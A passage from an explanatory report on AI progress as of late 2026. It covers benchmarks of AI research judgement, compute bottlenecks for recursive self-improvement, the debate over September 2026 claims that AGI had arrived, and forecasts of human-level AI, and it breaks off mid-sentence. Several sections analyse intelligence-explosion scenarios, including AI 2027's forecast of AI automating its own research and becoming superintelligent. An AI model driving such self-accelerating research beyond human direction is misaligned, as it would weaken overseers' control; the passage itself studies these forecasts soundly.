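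The quality of the final results improved much more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period. Recent models have therefore improved mainly at reaching a good result quickly, and less at reaching a better final result. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained an invention, and most adjusted or combined known methods. The human submissions contained no inventions either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to show who can invent something.

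Other details favour people. The strongest human researchers measured how much a result varied between identical runs and then ignored any smaller improvement, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also withheld the scoring method, as often happens in real research, and the multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the human experts always had the scores.

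TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem, where the evidence is less favourable to AI. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents the literature of several research areas up to the end of 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in 2026 by researchers from the same areas. The agents often found the directions people went on to pursue, but were much worse at turning them into the specific approaches people used. The comparison measures agreement with human researchers, so an excellent idea that nobody else had would count as a failure.

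Anthropic has a smaller test called TASTE, with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the test's preferred choice 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time at its highest effort, which is barely distinguishable from guessing on so few pairs.

### Would computing power for experiments run out?

Even researchers with excellent judgement need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and 90 percent for experiments and other training. A million AI systems working as researchers would need chips to run on, and would compete for the chips that run their experiments.

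How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard formula that gives research labour *L* and computing for experiments *E* equal weight, the speed of progress is

(½*L*^ρ + ½*E*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Suppose AI multiplies research labour by 1,000 while computing for experiments stays the same.

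| σ | What it means | Progress speeds up by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Thinking can replace many experiments | 266 times |
| 1 | The two replace each other moderately well | 32 times |
| 0.5 | Thinking is a poor replacement | 2 times |
| 0 | Every idea needs a fixed amount of computing | Not at all |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ with data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In their main model, labour and computing replace each other easily. When they allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models, they got a σ close to zero. They can't tell from their data which model is right, so their results are compatible with almost any row of the table.

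Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues against a strict cap. It quotes Epoch AI's case for one, that inputs in AI research probably can't replace each other well because inputs elsewhere in the economy often can't. One reply applies the formula to a company whose only computer is a clerk with an abacus. With σ at 0.5, modern chips could at most double the speed of its AI research, which is absurd. The formula therefore can't hold with one fixed σ over such a huge range of computing power. That is a good reason to distrust the exact caps in the table, but it doesn't show that today's companies are far from a real cap.

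Researchers could also get more from the same chips. They can test ideas on small models and extrapolate, as they already do with scaling laws, although some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. More efficient algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, and better judgement helps researchers waste fewer experiments. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a further obstacle, which is that training each new generation of models can take months. It concludes that both obstacles would slow progress but that researchers might find ways around them.

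Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips, a step Good took for granted in 1965. They found that this would require each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough, and they think the feedback is getting stronger.

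They did not include the choice of experiments, so Jaffe and Sherburn added it, using their finding that the best multiplier now doubles with every 4.6 points on the index. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, progress would then sustain itself under most of Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, progress would sustain itself only under the more optimistic assumptions, and only if experiments took no more than about 30 percent of spending. Experiments probably take more than that today, so on these figures partial automation would not be enough. The calculation also assumes that eight tasks on a single chip are a good guide to research that uses thousands of chips at once.

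Trammell proposes an experiment in which increasingly large groups of agents work for a fixed time on the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. Researchers would record the group size at which additional agents begin to duplicate one another's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that size can change.

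## Whether human-level AI has already been reached

The number of people whose work a thousand copies of an AI system can do depends on how much of a person's work one copy can do. In September 2026, two of the AI industry's best-known executives suggested that AGI had arrived. By many definitions, that would mean one copy can do nearly all of a person's work.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He thought people might later date the creation of AGI to this model. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026) reports that when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft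 and had become more of a mission-level idea. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

Neither man gave a definition or a test. According to Fortune (2026), Huang sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, and Gary Marcus asked whether this gave him a financial incentive. TechSpot reports that Huang had already declared AGI earlier that year, citing popular AI agents such as OpenClaw. Yet R&D World quotes him as conceding that 100,000 of those agents would have no chance of building Nvidia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

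Two indices that each combine many tests showed no unusual jump when GPT-6 Astra launched. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave the model 61 points on a general index, the same as OpenAI's previous model and five fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Epoch AI's index put Astra first by only 166 points to 164, and that Fable 5.1 was still ahead in software engineering. On those figures, if Astra was AGI, a rival company's model probably was too.

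### The case from philosophy and its critics

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks had made a more careful case in *Nature* seven months earlier. They took general intelligence to mean, informally, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. People judge that others have it from how they converse and solve problems, without examining their brains, and the four argued that machines should be judged the same way.

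They sorted the evidence into three levels, which Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego describes. The first requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They judged that the best language models had reached the first two levels, and noted that hardly any human reaches the third. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 came later and arguably belong at the third level, though only in one field.

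Much of the comment answers objections to the claim that AI has already reached human level. Models make things up, but people have false memories too. Models need far more data than children, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. Models don't set their own goals, but an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it only spoke when asked.

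The philosopher Daniel Story found a weakness in this, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. The definition refers to what humans can do, and humans do some cognitive tasks with their bodies, so Chen and his colleagues can't dismiss requiring those tasks as a bias in favour of humans. They could restrict the definition to tasks that need no body, but they would still have to show that models can do almost all of the remaining tasks, and Olympiad medals and good conversation cover only a small part of these.

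Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, objected to judging by behaviour at all. In principle, a large enough table of stored replies could hold any typed conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. To cover every conversation of a hundred words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, it would need

10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ entries

and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts that the table could never exist, and says it still proves that good output is not the same as intelligence. He adds that language models are unintelligent systems of a more practical size, but that assumes the point in dispute. His better argument is that it matters how a system came to produce its answers. Someone who knows that a shop sells convincing wax fruit has reason to look twice at an apple there.

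Vannacci (2026) makes a related argument in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. Engineers built language models and know that they work by statistical prediction, and he thinks this explains the models' behaviour without assuming that they are intelligent. To establish AGI, he argues, someone would have to show behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully account for. This standard seems impossible to meet, because the mechanism of a computer program always accounts for everything the program does. Knowing the rule used to train a model also doesn't explain how the model found a particular proof.

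In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus rely more on evidence. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident verdicts. They also argue that companies train models on material that resembles the tests, so scores overstate what the models can do elsewhere.

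The three writers discounted AI proofs in mathematics, arguing that they mostly recombined known techniques and that some of the problems had stayed open only because few people had worked on them. The second point does not apply to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was central to its field. Their complaint about tests is better supported, because AI systems have continued to score much lower on real work than on exams.

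### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the Astra release, the AGI Society, a group of AGI researchers, compared the model with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the society begins by conceding that no generally accepted test exists.

Astra was tested on several recent benchmarks, including FrontierMath and the computer-use test OSWorld. It scored 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. The AutomationBench score is low, but it is not a formal failure because these tests have no agreed pass mark for general intelligence.

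For two of the oldest proposals, Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the Society could cite only earlier GPT models. The Lovelace Test requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from the machine's design. The Society also notes that nobody had evaluated Astra directly on some other proposed dimensions of intelligence. Its list includes the coffee test, usually credited to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, which a language model can't attempt without a robot because the machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

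One proposal on the list does have a pass mark, which is at least eight of ten tasks. At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would reach it by the end of 2027. Brundage staked $20,000 on success against Marcus's $2,000. The tasks include understanding a new film well enough to know when to laugh, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them, according to the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. However, AI may have done one of the others, which is to turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI says Astra did this for the company's Navier–Stokes proof.

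A different, more capable OpenAI model had found that proof. The Society therefore warns against crediting one system with the combined abilities of several. A claim that Astra itself is AGI has to depend on what Astra can do, even though a company may not care which of its models does a job.

### Imitation and unfamiliar games

The case that human-level AI has already been reached is strongest under definitions based on behaviour. In text, models already pass for human in most short conversations. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to six tasks, including captioning pictures, estimating colours and predicting where a person will look. It reported 72,191 tests with 37 AI systems and 1,916 human judges, and found that the gap between people and machines was narrowing.

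ARC-AGI-3 tests learning, which was expected to be harder for machines. It puts a player into an unfamiliar game without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two widely different sets of scores for the model.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
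| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The difference comes from memory. A game can take hundreds of turns, and the software sends the model a new request at each stage. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it has written. In the adapted setup, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets long. Astra did well even at low effort when its reasoning was preserved, so in the standard setup it was probably losing track of the game more than failing to understand it.

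ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, uses the standard setup to compare companies on equal terms and thinks a future AGI should be able to handle it. But human test-takers kept their memories from one move to the next, so the adapted setup is closer to their conditions. OpenAI's announcement gave only the higher score. By November, according to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 percent in the adapted setup and 70.3 percent in the standard one, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent.

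The foundation had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated, for each level, the median number of actions among those who finished it. In the adapted setup at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this measure to keep separating people from machines, and the foundation calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do. The result supports the view that current models can learn.

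Astra doesn't fully satisfy the definition behind the test. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and says it is not claiming that Astra qualifies. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most of life. Huxiu also points out that Astra invented a compact notation for tracking each game but discarded it afterwards. A person who learned forty such games would probably get better at learning the next one.

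### Paid work

OpenAI's Charter sets the standard as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. The company has its own test of professional tasks, GDPval, but has not published a GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026).

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) is a more direct test. It uses freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. AI agents are given the same assignments, and human judges decide whether a client would find the result at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By Anthropic's figures of November 2026, the best system, Claude Fable 5.2, succeeded on 41.3 percent, and Astra, the model that Huang called AGI, succeeded on about 21 percent.

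Whether 41.3 percent counts as human-level depends on which people the model is compared with. No single freelancer could do most of these projects, since an animator usually can't design a house. If general intelligence means being as versatile as one person, as Chen and colleagues argue, Fable 5.2 may already have passed that mark on these projects. The Charter and the surveys of researchers compare machines with the people who do each job, and by that comparison the model still loses more often than it wins.

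Other tests of work also support the lower reading, including Hong's at Epoch AI, which no model passed. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12 percent on tasks from eleven lucrative fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. They chose those fields because they expect advanced AI to be most valuable there. They left out others, such as insurance and government, so the score is weak evidence about ordinary office work.

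Huxiu also describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The system fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave requests with little scrutiny, and lost $62,000 in the first four months. This is only one shop, and many new shops with human managers also lose money. But a test made up of separate tasks can easily miss how a system handles ordinary decisions such as when to pay rent or approve leave.

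### Easy questions and physical tasks

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was very confident that researchers could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) looked for such things by writing 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that at least one model had got wrong. Of the 18 models they tested, the best five got 96 to 98 percent right on a single attempt. The average for those five fell to 86 percent when a model had to answer correctly on every repeated attempt and every slightly altered version of a question. Nearly three-quarters of the errors were mistakes in seeing what was in a picture.

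The exam's questions grew out of earlier failures, so it probably makes models look less reliable than they are in ordinary use. But even small error rates matter in long tasks. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, completes the whole task without an error only 54 percent of the time. An agent that checks its work will do better if it can notice its errors, but a misread picture is hard to catch by looking at it again. The same weakness appears in longer work, where Huxiu puts Astra's time horizon at 12 hours for a 50 percent success rate but only 70 minutes for 80 percent.

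Hardly any results show whether AI has reached human level in physical work. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon be able to read Shakespeare and grease a car, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* A language model can now discuss Shakespeare at length. The AGI Society's list of robot research includes Waymo's driverless taxis, which have had fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the company's published comparisons, but their software can't do other physical jobs such as greasing a car. Nobody has shown one system that can do the range of manual jobs an ordinary adult can in unfamiliar homes and workshops, so AI is still far from meeting the surveys' definition, which covers every task.

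### Did the goalposts move?

People who think AGI has arrived often accuse sceptics of raising the standard after each success. Musser agrees that the field used to do this, for instance after machines beat people at chess and Go. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told him that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. Agüera y Arcas considers generality separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general although they could barely put a sentence together. He therefore thinks AGI arrived with language models several years ago.

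The history of the term gives this some support. Huxiu recounts that in 2001 a group of researchers wanted a title for a book about their field's original ambition, because people had started calling spam filters artificial intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". A model that writes code, translates and discusses medicine is clearly more general than a spam filter. But the original ambition was to give machines the whole of human intelligence, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that early definitions emphasised dependable performance in new situations. Ben Goertzel, another early promoter of the term, says Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and lacks a creative spark.

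Some changes of standard were also reasonable. Researchers once took chess as a sign of general intelligence because they expected a machine that played it well to be able to do much else. The machine that beat the world champion could do nothing else, which showed that chess was a poor test. This defence works less well for the imitation game, because it was meant to cover almost any subject and many people lost interest in it only when machines began to pass.

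A fairer check uses standards written before the latest models existed. OpenAI adopted its Charter in 2018, and surveys of researchers have kept the same test, which covers every task, since 2016. Neither standard has become stricter, and no model has met either. The ten tasks in the Marcus–Brundage bet date from 2024, so Marcus did not invent them to exclude Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* objects that several of them look more like superintelligence, which is fair, since they include Nobel-calibre discoveries. Brockman loosened the standard when he called AGI a mission-level idea, since his company's Charter still defines it by work.

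### What doesn't depend on the definition

By any of these definitions, the best models are no longer narrow programs. One model can hold a conversation, write software and learn an unfamiliar game, and in some subjects it outperforms nearly everyone. But no system has matched people across the full range of intellectual work, since the best one still fails more than half of a set of remote freelance projects. If human-level AI means doing roughly that full range of work as well as people do, it had not arrived by December 2026.

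Someone who prefers a looser definition of AGI can reasonably say that it is here, but can't then assume it will have the consequences that other people expected from AGI under a stricter definition. If AGI means a system as versatile as one educated person, an employer would still need to see how well it does the firm's accounts to know whether it could replace the accountant.

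## Forecasts to 2050 as they stand in late 2026

Forecasters who agree that human-level AI has not yet arrived disagree by decades about when it will. In November 2026, one research group gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Six months earlier, the median answers from a large panel of experts implied that the probability of AGI having arrived would first pass 50 percent in the late 2050s.

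### A tournament that ended before ChatGPT

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month forecasting tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Participants argued in teams and competed for prizes for good reasoning (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They last changed their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists.

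| Group | Number who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27 to 32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12 to 15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

The experts' 45.5 percent therefore comes from 15 people at most, and only five of them specialised in AI. The others worked on subjects such as nuclear war and biological risks.

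The answers also depended heavily on the wording. In a survey just after the tournament, the Institute defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that changes the economy as profoundly as that would. The median superforecaster gave this a 13 percent chance by 2070, lower than the chance of Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050. Perhaps they expected Bostrom to accept a lower standard. The superforecasters' answers were also inconsistent within the second survey. About 26 percent of them put the chance of AGI by 2070 at half or more, while about 38 percent agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years.

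### Turning many answers into one date

The AI Impacts survey of late 2023 has a much larger sample. Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. The survey's forecast gives a 50 percent chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, based on 1,714 answers. For every occupation, the date is 2116, based on 774 answers. The date for tasks barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. It then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

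Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement. Suppose three researchers put the chance by 2050 at 90, 20 and 10 percent. Their average is 40 percent, but the median, or middle answer, is 20 percent. So a few people who are very confident of an early date can raise the average a lot without changing the median.

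The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, so its results are not directly comparable with the AI Impacts dates. The institute asks for the chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median chance of 80 percent for both groups, and a median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

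Multiplying the experts' two sets of answers gives a rough chance for each date.

| By | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.8 × 0.50 = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% |

Two imaginary panels of three people show how far off such a product of medians can be.

| Panelist | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
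|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1: Ann | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Panel 1: Ben | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Panel 1: Cleo | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Panel 2: Dan | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Panel 2: Eve | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Panel 2: Finn | 100% | 80% | 80% |

The median answers in both panels are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. But the median panelist's forecast for AGI by 2050 is 47.5 percent in the first panel and 25 percent in the second. Forty percent is a fair summary of the LEAP result, though it could be off by about ten points in either direction.

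The question also depends on what the panelists agree on. People argued about AGI in September 2026 over much weaker evidence. If the panelists argue for several years after a system meets the definition, the date will be later than when the capability arrived.

Even so, superforecasters seem to have moved a long way since 2022. That year they put the chance at 20.5 percent by 2050, while the same multiplication now yields about 40 percent by 2047. The wording and many of the forecasters differ, but answers to another LEAP question suggest a similar shift. Panelists twice forecast how much AI will have changed society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels, about twice as much as the experts'.

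### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project is a small research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Its forecasters build a model of AI research instead of asking a panel. They choose a milestone, estimate how much effective compute it requires, and simulate how quickly a leading company will reach it as AI does a growing share of the research.

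The first milestone in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) is the Automated Coder, which arrives when the leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The update estimates the milestone's requirements in three ways.

The oldest of these uses METR's time horizons. In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo assumed that an Automated Coder must be able to do tasks that take a person one year, rather than the three years he had previously required, with 80 percent success. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Nobody knows the right requirement, and Lifland and his colleagues doubt that any finite horizon would guarantee an Automated Coder.

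They prefer to use coding speed-up, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. A speed-up of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so they extrapolate the part above 1:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up now − 1))

Kokotajlo's middle estimates in August 2026 were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20:

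5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The present speed-up is hard to measure. A METR study found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thinks this is too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April 2026, but people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. A doubling time of ten months instead of five would delay the date about as much as starting from 1.04.

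The third method uses AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues find somewhat encouraging. But the agreement is weaker evidence because the methods aren't independent. Programmers' speed, AI companies' revenue and METR's scores have all risen quickly for the same reason, so if progress slowed, all three forecasts would be too early.

The full model includes the feedback from AI to AI research, which the simple calculation leaves out. Each forecaster then adjusts the model's results by judgement. In August they gave these dates for the Automated Coder, assuming companies go as fast as they technically can.

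| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three of them work on the same model, and their 90 percent dates are forty years apart.

### The revision of November 2026

These dates lasted less than three months. From August to October, a METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining whether AI was speeding up research there. The team studied internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did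 not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

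In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. Lifland and colleagues concluded that the model had been wrong and looked for the cause, but found no clear one.

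They then made new forecasts for two later milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters now expect this in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The second is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. They give it a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

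The researcher forecast rests on more than the faulty model. Simple extrapolations, such as one based on the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The original model, restricted to simulated histories that match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. But nearly all of these methods project a trend that is about a year old, and several start from one company's reports about itself.

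### What each date refers to

| Forecast | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050 |
| 2022 tournament, experts | The same | 45.5% by 2050 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2116 |
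| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a limited cost | About 40% by 2050 |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | A company would sooner lose its software engineers than its coding AI | 50% by November 2027 to January 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 |
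| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Only the last row is close to the LEAP question, because an AI that replaces programmers or AI researchers is not necessarily at human level in law or medicine. That row sets a higher standard of skill than the LEAP question, but it doesn't require anyone to sell the system at a reasonable price or most of a panel to agree about it. The LEAP panelists also answered before METR's report and the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026. These differences might account for several years of the gap between the forecasts, but not for three decades, so there is a real disagreement, mostly about whether AI that does AI research will make progress keep speeding up.

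### How earlier forecasts turned out

The Project's best-known forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI takes over programming at the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They chose 2027 because it was their single most likely year, although their medians were later. *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

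In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures with what had happened. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, more than the predicted $18 billion. They estimated that overall progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026 and to a range of 70 to 90 percent in August.

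The end of 2027 is 33 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the progress it forecasts for that period would take 51 months, until mid-2029. At 75 percent, it would take 44 months, until the end of 2028. A delay of 12 to 18 months is a small error for a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast.

The grade has two weaknesses. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, and they averaged measures of very different importance. How much AI speeds up AI research matters most to the scenario, and this speedup was behind schedule in February. They read METR's report as showing that it was five months ahead of schedule by November.

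Kokotajlo has also moved his forecasts both later and earlier. While he was writing the scenario, his median for the start of an intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. His median for the Automated Coder, which should come earlier, was late 2029 at the start of 2026, mid-2028 in April and November 2027 in August. Updating on evidence is reasonable, but after a two-year shift in eight months, his forecast could easily shift back by as much.

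Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that developments they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Both Todd and a large survey of AI researchers greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher score than most panelists expected. The best score had passed that by the end of 2025 and reached 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI's models did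 so in September 2026 with the Navier–Stokes result.

LEAP's forecasts have had the same trouble. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. In the spring of 2026 the median expert expected METR's 80 percent time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Three days before that survey ended, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos.

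These errors are a good reason to suspect that LEAP's date of 2050 is too late. They don't show by how much, because nearly all of them concern test scores and revenue over a year or two, and a system can exceed every forecast on FrontierMath and still be unable to run a small shop. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP by 2026.

Nobody can yet test a forecaster's accuracy on human-level AI itself. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They think the evidence for earlier dates is stronger because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved in that direction. This agreement offers some support, but the three sources are not fully independent, because the people behind them read about the same new models at about the same time.

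### Electricity, chips and money

The largest training runs have grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, and the electricity supply can't grow nearly that fast. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable. They used about 485 in 2025, which implies growth of about 15 percent a year. The IEA attributes about three-quarters of the increase to AI. LEAP's experts expected similar growth, with a median forecast that the capacity of the world's largest data centres would rise from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 at the end of 2030.

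A company can still enlarge its training runs faster than that by buying more efficient chips and by using a larger share of the world's capacity. Suppose chips do 40 percent more operations per watt each year. Total computing power then grows by a factor of 1.4 × 1.15, or about 1.6, and a training run that grows fourfold increases its share 2.5 times a year. If the largest run used 1 percent of the world's capacity in 2026, its share would be

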